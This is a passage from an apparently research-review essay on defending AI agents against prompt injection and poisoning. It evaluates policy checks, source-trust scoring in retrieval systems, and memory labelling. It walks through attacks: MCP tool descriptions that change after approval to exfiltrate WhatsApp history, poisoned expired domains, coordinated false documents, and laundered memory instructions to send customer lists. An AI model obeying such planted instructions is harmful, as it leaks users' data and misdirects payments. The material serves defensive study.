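Designers of fixed policy checks hope the checks will escape this pattern, but few people have tested whether they do. Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES owe most of their reputation to fixed benchmarks, as the twelve broken defences did. Their June 2026 experiment is one of the few independent tests.

The researchers tested Progent, which compares the name and arguments of each tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call the rules don't allow. Progent doesn't track where the arguments came from, so this tested rule-based checks in general, not trust labels. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading what the tools return. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at that model to try to make it permit a harmful action.

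The experiments used three of AgentDojo's four suites, with eight user tasks from each and three runs of every test. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The last row gives the average share of tasks the agent completed under attack.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attacks that succeeded | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
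| Workspace: attacks that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average: attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average: tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks by about five-sixths, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The banking results are the most persuasive because the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with or without Progent, while attacks fell by nine-tenths, so the rules were separating harmful calls from legitimate ones. The Slack results are weaker evidence because Progent more than halved the number of tasks the agent completed, and an agent that can do very little is also hard to misuse.

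Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, mostly to write and update its rules.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and it may have been weak. They suspect that disguising the harmful action to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The workspace suite provides no evidence about the defence, because the small agent ignored the injections there even without it. The three runs gave very similar numbers, but they repeated the same tasks with the same attacks, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold for other tasks or attacks.

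The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on the same principle and so stands to gain from a result in Progent's favour. They are open about the test's limits, and their figures are close to those of Progent's designers, who were not neutral either and found that between about 0.5% and 4.2% of their adaptive attacks succeeded with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that stays entirely within what the rules permit, which they describe as the next thing to test.

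### What a guarantee covers and what a low rate covers

Under a policy that accepts only trusted account numbers, no email can put the fraudster's number into a payment, as long as the labels are right and the software checks every payment. This holds even if the fraudster writes a thousand versions, studies the policy and trains an automated attacker against it. In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* is zero for this harm, however large *n* becomes. FIDES allowed no successful injections on AgentDojo, which is consistent with this, but the argument does not depend on any benchmark.

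It also makes adaptive testing simpler. Testers can assume that an injection worked rather than search for the best one, then give the attacker control of everything the model writes and see what the policy check still allows, as Kim and colleagues did with Flowsh. Testers cannot take this shortcut with a detector or a trained model, because the test has to find out whether the injection works.

The guarantee covers only what the rule forbids, so an attacker can still try to inflate an amount, corrupt a summary or get the clerk to approve an exception. It also fails if the labels are wrong, so a capable attacker will target them. Progent's guarantee is weaker because a model writes its rules, and those rules may not match what a task needs.

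A falling attack success rate is valuable because it means that attacks now in circulation work less often and that a new attacker probably has to work harder. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that preventing injection is impossible in general but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". One of his readers doubted that it is impossible, suggesting that models with a different architecture might separate instructions from data. For the models that companies use today, nobody has shown a limit on how often a better attacker could succeed. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% when only the attacker changed.

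The number of attacks also matters, even when the success rate is low. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% carried over to real mail, one of those thousand agents would obey on average. Many companies could accept that risk for an assistant that sorts mail, because someone can move a misfiled message back. The risk is much harder to accept for an assistant that decides where supplier payments go, since a fraudster needs only one company to pay.

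## How well language models judge sources

Runtime judgement depends on how a model weighs one source against another, and attack success rates show little about this. The model has to work out whose text it is reading, know which sources deserve more weight, and let that knowledge affect its decision. Four studies from 2026 tested these abilities, mostly without hidden instructions, and found that models can often recognise a weak source and still rely on it.

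### Who wrote the text

Developers train models to rank instructions by the role of the message they appear in, which works only if the model keeps track of the roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models do this. The researchers wrapped identical copies of passages from ordinary web pages in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent the text. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

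Researchers applied the classifier to text from 200 real conversations, using four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. When they put users' text inside the markers for tool output, the classifier should have identified it as tool output. Instead it gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it was tool output. In one conversation about gardening, which they examined in detail, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% inside markers that assigned everything to the user.

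These models therefore infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. The classifier measures only how a model represents text, and a model may still refuse a request that it represents as the user's. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a marker inside the model's context is a weak label, unlike the labels that FIDES keeps in ordinary software.

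### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models respond when two documents conflict on a fact. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that gave, for example, different nationalities for the same invented person, and asked 13 open-weight models which was right. The sources were invented too, so the models could not draw on knowledge of a particular newspaper or agency.

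To isolate the effect of a source, they compared the model's answers with and without the source names:

preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named),

where *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the first table. A positive value means that the first table's source carries more weight than the second's.

All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These are reasonable defaults, but the models could judge only by the names, and anyone can put a name like "Civil Registry" on a page they wrote.

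Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users who made the opposite claim:

- When two users each had their own table with the same claim, the models' preferences shifted by 33.9 percentage points on average, and all 13 sided with the users.
- When the two users shared a single table, preferences shifted by only 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government.
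- When one user's table simply appeared twice, preferences shifted by 30.0 points, and all 13 models again sided with the user.

So the models were responding mainly to the repeated text, and much less to the number of people behind it. This matters for retrieval because an attacker who can add one page to an index can usually add several.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for kinds of source absent from the training data.

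The models had to answer without reasoning first, and most are now well behind the best available, so newer models may do better. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer contradicted the preference the same model had shown when the facts conflicted. A company that tests its assistant by asking which sources it trusts could therefore get a misleading result.

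### Impossible statistics

A reviewer could check whether the content makes sense rather than rely on the source's name. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models do this. Each model estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, after reading a workplace message thread in which four sources gave their own estimates. One source described a sound method, and the researchers varied the statistics that came with it.

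In one version, a survey of 2,400 customers produced a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval is a range meant to capture the true value in 95% of such surveys. For a survey of that size it should extend about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, on each side of 75%. The reported interval is nearly 60 times too narrow.

When the models saw this claim alone and were told to review the statistics, they identified the specific flaw in 95% to 100% of trials. Spotting a flaw in a marketing study took specialist knowledge, and the best model found it only 23% of the time. All six models also criticised every valid claim, so asking for criticism doesn't separate good evidence from bad.

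In the message thread, the models made much less use of this ability. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence as

(ŷ − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the figure from the source under test and *c* is the average of the others. A value of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase.

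The table shows the influence of a source that disagreed with all the others. In the last two columns, the models also had a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
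| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their results can also be read more hopefully, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4's trust in the valid ones fell very little. However, the prompt was a checklist that only someone who already knew what was wrong could write. A more realistic instruction, to verify that each source's statistics are consistent, clearly widened the gap only for Opus 4.5.

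Some models noticed a problem with a source and endorsed the source anyway. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the narrow interval in 29% of its written reasoning on the customer survey, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases. In one, it called the interval suspicious and then decided to give "significant weight" to the analysis. A doubt expressed in a reviewer's reasoning therefore may not have affected its verdict.

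The models discounted sources whose technical terms were unrelated to the question. They reacted to whether the method sounded suitable but seldom checked the numbers against it. A fraudulent supplier could presumably exploit the same weakness with a plausible story about a bank merger.

### Recognising a good record without using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested separately whether language models recognise a reliable source and whether they rely on it. The researchers built 500 scenarios and ran 13 models on them. In the central test, two sources disagreed about which of two things was true. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing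 else.

They measured the influence of the records as

Δ = *P*(B | B's source has the better record) − *P*(B | A's source has the better record),

where *P*(B) is the share of cases in which the model chose claim B. They did not mark any choice as correct, because the scenarios did not settle who was right. Simple probability still gives a benchmark. If the two claims are equally likely at the start, the sources make independent errors and their records reflect their true accuracy, the chance that the better source is right is

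(7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 7/8.

A model that maximized its accuracy would therefore always side with the better source, and Δ would be 100 percentage points.

The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the models' choices changed when the reports came from separate observations instead of one shared observation.

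| Model | Identified the better record | Influence of the record (Δ) | Influence of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

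All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but Qwen3.8-27B made no use of this ability, while GPT-6 Sol followed the better source every time. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol shows that this weakness is not inherent in language models. It also means a company could change its assistant's judgement considerably by upgrading the model, without changing the assistant's instructions.

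Some models were influenced by irrelevant factors. Reversing the order of the reports changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points. But when the scenario included a trusted record that settled the question, all six models in the table answered correctly at least 96% of the time. For the supplier's invoice, this supports giving the model a verified fact rather than asking it to judge the email's credibility.

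Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve three Qwen models' judgement. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the record's influence from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the facts in a table made no real difference, but adding a general rule on how to weigh evidence raised the influence to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B finished at 65.0. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout, so a written rule cannot be relied on to work in every model.

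### TriShieldRAG's trust score

Models often use what they know about sources poorly, so a system can instead calculate a trust score for each document and discard those that score too low. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind for retrieval, which screens documents when they enter the index, scores those that a search returns, and has three models from different companies answer the question and vote.

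The score combines a stored label with two measurements made at query time:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

Provenance is 1.0 for sources on an approved list, 0.5 for unknown sources and 0.1 for sources marked as poisoned. Consistency measures how much of the document's wording appears in the other search results. Relevance is the search software's measure of how well the document matches the question. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

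The table works through three cases. The consistency and relevance values in the last two are made up for illustration.

| Document | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False page from a source wrongly marked as approved | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Kept |
| Honest page from an unknown source | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | Dropped |
| False page marked as poisoned, with several similar pages beside it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.485 | Kept |

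In the first case, the false page agrees with nothing and barely matches the question, but its label alone adds 0.45 to its score. The other two terms can't be negative, so a poisoned document wrongly marked as trusted always scores at least 0.45, and the scoring stage can never drop it. Mohanty and colleagues present this minimum as a guarantee for honest documents with correct labels, and say that it depends on attackers being unable to fake the label. But if a company approves its whole internal wiki and someone then alters the page on changes to bank details, the altered page still scores at least 0.45.

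The third case shows the opposite weakness. Even a document with the worst label can stay if an attacker supplies enough similar documents to raise its consistency.

### TriShieldRAG's blind spot

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions, using 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and five false documents per question from an earlier study. The attack succeeded 79% of the time with no defence and 1% with all three stages. The first stage accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Each false document contained the target question word for word, and this alone put it exactly at the threshold for rejection.

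When the attackers left the question out and used ordinary titles, the first stage caught none of the 500 false documents. The full system then gave the attacker's answer in 62% of cases, compared with 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the rates were 85% and 86%. The researchers had marked every false document as poisoned, so these failures happened with correct labels. The researchers did not measure the effect of giving a false document a trusted label.

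Mohanty and colleagues identify the blind spot as shared evidence. The scoring stage and the panel rely on the same set of retrieved documents, so an attacker who corrupts that set can defeat both. To show this, they fixed how many of the system's five documents were false, with the first stage already bypassed.

| False documents out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the three models |
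|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

A panel of models from three companies agreed most when all its evidence was false. Using different companies' models gave little protection because the models all read the same documents.

The consistency score also failed earlier than its designers expected. They had predicted that false documents would outscore honest ones once more than half of the set was false. On the main set of questions, this happened at 21%, because pages that an attacker writes to support one claim share a lot of wording. On two other collections, it happened at 25% and 56%. Their formula for predicting the threshold failed on the third collection, so for now a company would have to measure the threshold on its own documents.

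The reason the full system did worse than no defence on the main questions is less clear. The paper attributes this to a step that removes the least trusted documents when the panel disagrees, because by then those documents may be the accurate ones. But in the controlled test, that step removed no accurate documents once three or more of the five were false. It removed accurate documents most often when there was no attack, in 11 of 100 questions, apparently because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

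### TrustPropRAG

TriShieldRAG scores each document only against the others that the same search returned. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) score the whole collection in advance with TrustPropRAG, which spreads human ratings of some documents to related ones.

It first builds a graph that links related documents. A positive link joins two documents that support each other or come from the same source, and a negative link joins two that contradict each other. Each document *i* then gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The software chooses the scores that minimise

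Σ₊ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ₋ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + λ Σ (τᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The first sum pulls together the scores of documents joined by a positive link, and the second pushes apart the scores of those joined by a negative link. The third keeps each rated document's score close to its rating *y*ᵢ, which is 0.9 for reliable and 0.1 for unreliable. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ reflects confidence in the link, and λ sets how much the ratings count.

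Suppose an accounts clerk rates the company's supplier record as reliable, but a wiki page gives a different account number. A second page has the same author as the first. The record scores 0.9, so the page that contradicts it scores 0.1, and the second page also scores 0.1 because of the shared author. Nobody has rated either page, and the second may not even mention the account. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the clerk had wrongly rated the record as unreliable, both pages would score 0.9.

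TrustPropRAG ranks documents for each question by weighting trust at 60% and relevance at 40%. It also shows the scores to the model that writes the answer.

Li and Chen tested TrustPropRAG on three collections of roughly 800 to 1,000 documents, with correct ratings for 30% of the documents. With ordinary retrieval, 38% to 57% of the top five documents were true, compared with 77% to 96% with TrustPropRAG. Its share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Adding the trust scores to the prompt as plain text, with the same retrieved documents, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers from 28% to 35%, so a model can make some use of a label it reads.

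The researchers then made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. Even with 40% wrong, TrustPropRAG answered more questions correctly than it did with no ratings, whatever share of the documents had ratings. They ran this test on one collection with one model. The wrong ratings were also random, so correct ones still outnumbered them three to two and could offset them through the graph. An attacker would aim false ratings at a few related documents. Li and Chen prove that a rating's possible influence shrinks rapidly with distance in the graph, so honest ratings elsewhere might do little to correct a concentrated attack.

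The test collections also made the task easier. Two of them had no information about sources, so the researchers invented source groups, each containing only true or only false documents. One correct rating could then reveal whether a whole group was true. Without these groups, the share of true documents in the top five fell from 92% to 79%, still above the 62% from using the ratings without spreading them. Real sources are more mixed. For example, a supplier's mailbox can hold years of honest invoices and one fraudulent email.

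### Estimating reliability from agreement

Human ratings take effort to collect, so some systems estimate reliability from agreement alone. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this for whole sources before the system goes into use:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Ask each source a set of test questions and take a weighted vote on each answer.
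3. Work out the share of each source's answers that match the winning answers, and use it to set a new weight.
4. Repeat the vote with the new weights until they stop changing.

To answer a real question, the system takes a weighted vote among the most reliable sources with relevant information. This works better than ordinary retrieval when sources differ in reliability. In the tests, each source had its own chance of being right, as low as 10% in the harshest setting. This setup represents careless sources better than a group that lies together.

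Coordination is a serious problem because the first round is a simple majority vote. Suppose there are five sources, and a fraudster controls three that always give the same false answers. The false answers win the first vote three to two. The new weight is

*v* = *N* × *w* − 1,

where *N* is the number of sources and *w* is the share of matching answers. The fraudster's sources get 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, and the honest ones get 5 × 0 − 1 = −1. In the next round, the honest sources count against their own answers. With three honest sources and two false ones, the method would work just as decisively in the other direction. A patient attacker could also answer the test questions honestly and lie later about the one fact that matters.

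*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks agreement after each search instead. A model answers the question separately from each retrieved document, and a second, smaller model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The software then picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. Because the model reads each document on its own, a false document can't distort the answer drawn from an honest one. TriShieldRAG's panel lacks this protection, and Mohanty and colleagues consider separate reading a sounder design than their own.

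If the second model detects contradictions perfectly and fewer than half of the documents are false, the system selects exactly the honest documents. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for imperfect detection. If at most one fifth of the documents are false and the error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting a false document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 20 documents, 16 of them honest, this result holds only if the second model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 3% of the time. Its accuracy is about 91% on standard tests of spotting contradictions and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. These tests measure a slightly different task, and the scores don't establish that the system meets the 3% condition.

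In Li and Chen's tests, TrustPropRAG gave more correct answers than ReliabilityRAG in every comparison, such as 55% against 45% on Natural Questions with one search method. But TrustPropRAG had correct ratings for 30% of the documents, while ReliabilityRAG had none. On 100 questions with conflicts that arose naturally on the web, the two systems' scores differed by only three questions.

ReliabilityRAG fails when coordinated false documents outnumber the honest ones in the search results, even if it detects contradictions perfectly, because the false documents then form the largest consistent set. The attacker doesn't need a majority in the whole collection. A smaller set can also succeed if the honest documents don't address the question. If only the fraudulent email mentions the supplier's new account, nothing contradicts it. A majority is difficult to get on the public web, where high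 search rankings are hard to win, but an employee may only need to write a few pages to get one on a company wiki.

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. A record made at ingestion can show whether they are, even when the text of the documents doesn't. If the record shows that one account edited all five wiki pages that support a payment procedure, software can count them as one source, or a model can take the shared editor into account. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling models whether two matching reports came from the same original observation. This information changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3, although the same fact had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the main experiment.

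## Labels that no longer match their source

A label can be right when software attaches it and wrong by the time a policy check reads it. Someone may have edited the text. The source may have a new owner, or an intruder may have taken it over. A model may have summarised the text or saved it to memory without keeping the label. Or the company may have changed its rules about what it trusts.

### Text that changes after approval

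Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside programs. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn how to use it, so whoever writes the description can also give the model instructions. Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers, but whose description also tells the model to read a private file and pass on the contents as a "sidenote".

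A careful user might spot a malicious tool description before approving the tool, but the description can change afterwards. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, targets an agent that is also connected to the messaging service WhatsApp. As Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* retells the attack, a developer installs and approves a seemingly harmless trivia tool, and the tool's server then switches to a malicious description. The next time the developer asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message, it replaces the recipient with the attacker's number and sends the developer's entire message history. The approval was reasonable for the original description, but the software applied it to the malicious one.

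*MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quotes a security researcher who says the standard allows such changes by design, without notifying users or asking for their consent again. The coding tool Cursor had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-54136). According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, Cursor approved a named entry in a settings file once, then ran whatever command was listed under that name each time the project opened.

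### Sources that change hands

The best-documented case of sources changing hands comes from image datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that contain web addresses and captions but not the images. Anyone training a model on such a dataset downloads the images later, sometimes when the list is years old. If a domain's registration has lapsed by then, a stranger can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses.

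The researchers could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 images and trained a model that then misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. They also bought some lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

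An agent with a list of approved websites has the same weakness, because the list records domain names, and a domain name can change owners.

### Labels lost in summaries

When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Any text from a stranger's web page that the summary repeated therefore acquired the user's label.

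In Progent, a model writes the rules from the user's request. Progent's own integrations do this once per session, while Fei and colleagues had the model write new rules for each request. With rules fixed at the start, the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41 when the rules were renewed.

In one test, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, gives a different account number as plain data. After compaction reduces the conversation to a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Rules written from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when one model wrote them, and in 59% when a newer model did. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed it. An agent acting under the rules from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

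Under their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the rules receives only the user's messages. Software signs each message on arrival and copies it word for word across the compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent may not call any tools, so an attacker who can tamper with the record can still stop the agent. In 40 attacked runs, seven attacks succeeded without this protection and none succeeded with it while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 tasks in the better of two arrangements, compared with 27 when it had the full conversation.

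### Rules that change

Since 15 October 2026, OpenAI's Codex reviewer has attributed these summaries to the assistant instead of the user. A summary saved in September under the user's label therefore had the wrong label by November under the new rule, although nobody had edited it. Fei and colleagues tested both versions of the reviewer with saved summaries they had edited to falsely report that the user had requested a payment. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none.

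Companies change their rules often, and agents with long-term memory may store the old rule beside the new one. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested how five memory systems handle a cancelled rule. In one of their nine scenarios, an old policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors and a new one forbade it. Two systems returned the cancelled rule every time and ranked it above its replacement, one by default and the other only after the researchers switched off a filter. Agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

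Both systems had marked the old rule as cancelled, but the mark stayed in the database and did not reach the agent, which received two contradictory statements with nothing to show which was current. In another test, the researchers supplied the new rule as ordinary text and left each system to work out that it replaced the old one. Three of the five systems recorded the cancellation in none of the nine scenarios, and the other two recorded it in four and six.

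### Estimating the share of stale labels

A simple model shows how the time between renewals affects the share of stale labels. Suppose that sources go bad at rate *r* and that the company renews its labels every *T* months. At a time *t* after renewal, the stale share is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaged over the whole period, it is

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

If 1% of sources go bad each month and the company renews labels once a year, *rT* is 0.12. Over the year, an average of 5.8% of labels are stale, and the share reaches 11.3% just before renewal. Monthly renewal would cut the average to 0.5%. When *rT* is small, the average is close to *rT*/2, so renewing twice as often roughly halves the average.

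The model assumes that every source has the same constant risk of going bad, that sources go bad independently and do not recover, and that each renewal corrects every stale label. The last assumption is especially optimistic. If each renewal found only half of the stale labels, the average share of stale labels under yearly renewal would eventually settle at about 15%.

The 1% rate is only an illustration. Carlini and colleagues' data give a rough lower estimate for one kind of change. In 2022, expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in a dataset from 2010, 4.51% in one from 2014 and 3.70% in one from 2015. Each figure implies a rate of about 0.05% a month. At that rate, about 0.3% of labels would be stale on average if they were renewed yearly. These figures exclude domains that somebody had already bought, break-ins and edited pages. The constant rate fits newer datasets poorly, as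 one from 2021 had already reached 1.19%.

The average is useful in planning for accidents but is little help in planning for an attacker, who needs to compromise only the source that matters. Sources may also become untrustworthy together, since one break-in at a mail provider could affect many suppliers.

### The gap between check and use

Even a label renewed a moment ago can be out of date by the time an agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name, but an attacker swaps the file in between. Agents are especially vulnerable because a model may spend several seconds processing what it has read before acting on it.

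Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem for agents that use a web browser. Let *s*c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, *s*u its state when the agent acts, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s*c ≠ *s*u and Bind(*a*, *s*c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*u).

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is processing the page. The "buy" button hasn't moved, so the agent clicks it and pays $100 over the limit.

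The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that select a named element on the page often coped when a button moved, but agents that click at screen coordinates could hit an advertisement instead. Both designs still made errors when prices changed or codes expired. The researchers propose software that monitors the page while the model plans and cancels the action if the page has changed. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, though on a page with rotating advertisements it would presumably cancel many harmless actions.

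*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looks for the same weakness in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later relies on it having stayed the same. In the chat tasks, merging pairs of calls into single tools cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. All the paper's defences together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems low when 56 of the 66 tasks have this pattern. The reason may be the automatic detector, which found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. If so, the true share is much higher.

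Little research addresses this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only these two papers on it.

Runtime judgement makes the gap longer because judging takes time. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured about two seconds for a model to judge an item and 1.3 millionths of a second for a fixed check. To stop details from changing after approval, Louck proposes that the user's approval cover one use of one tool with an exact payee and amount, and that software refuse the call if either has changed. The approval can still be out of date if the supplier closes the account a minute later.

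### Labels in long-term memory

Memory can extend the time between ingestion and action from seconds to weeks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks that plant text in an agent's memory succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents. The agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they came from.

In Louck's example, an agent researching a task reads a web page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. The agent saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list. Louck calls this laundering. An attacker can also launder text by having a trusted tool repeat it, or by planting several copies that seem to confirm one another.

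Louck's system labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted even if the agent rewords it. The agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact payment. The table shows the average attack success rate across eight models.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
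|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| A score for how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| A record of what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's system | 0% | 0% |

In a separate test, a model scored memories for malice, but no setting worked well. When the model was strict enough to stop every laundered attack, it also blocked every legitimate action. It let through 25.9% of the attacks when it was lenient enough to allow all the legitimate actions.

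Louck built the competing defences. The fourth row represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES with a version that treats everything in memory as clean, so it is not evidence against designs that store labels with the data.

*SPA* restores the original trust label when it retrieves saved data. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. On Tuesday the planning model sees only a description of the saved invoice. When the software carries out the plan, it fetches the account number together with Monday's label, and rejects the payment if the account number isn't trusted enough.

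In tests that split AgentDojo tasks over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded with the labels on and 0.3% with them off. Because so few attacks succeeded even without the labels, the tests provide little evidence about whether the labels stop attacks. The paper acknowledges that the attacks were not designed to lie dormant in memory. The effect on ordinary tasks was clearer, as the share completed fell from 62.5% without the labels to 35.3% with them.

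SPA and Louck's system both keep a label attached, but neither updates it. If the company learns on Monday night that an intruder controls the supplier's mailbox, a payment on Tuesday still relies on the label assigned earlier on Monday. Shen and colleagues point out that Louck's design fixes a record's authority when the agent saves it and does not limit what the record can do after the company withdraws that authority. It would be safer to store the origin, such as the supplier's address and the date, and look up the source's current standing when the agent proposes to act. Only the list of standings would then need updating, because the origin doesn't change.

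### What a fresh judgement can and cannot see

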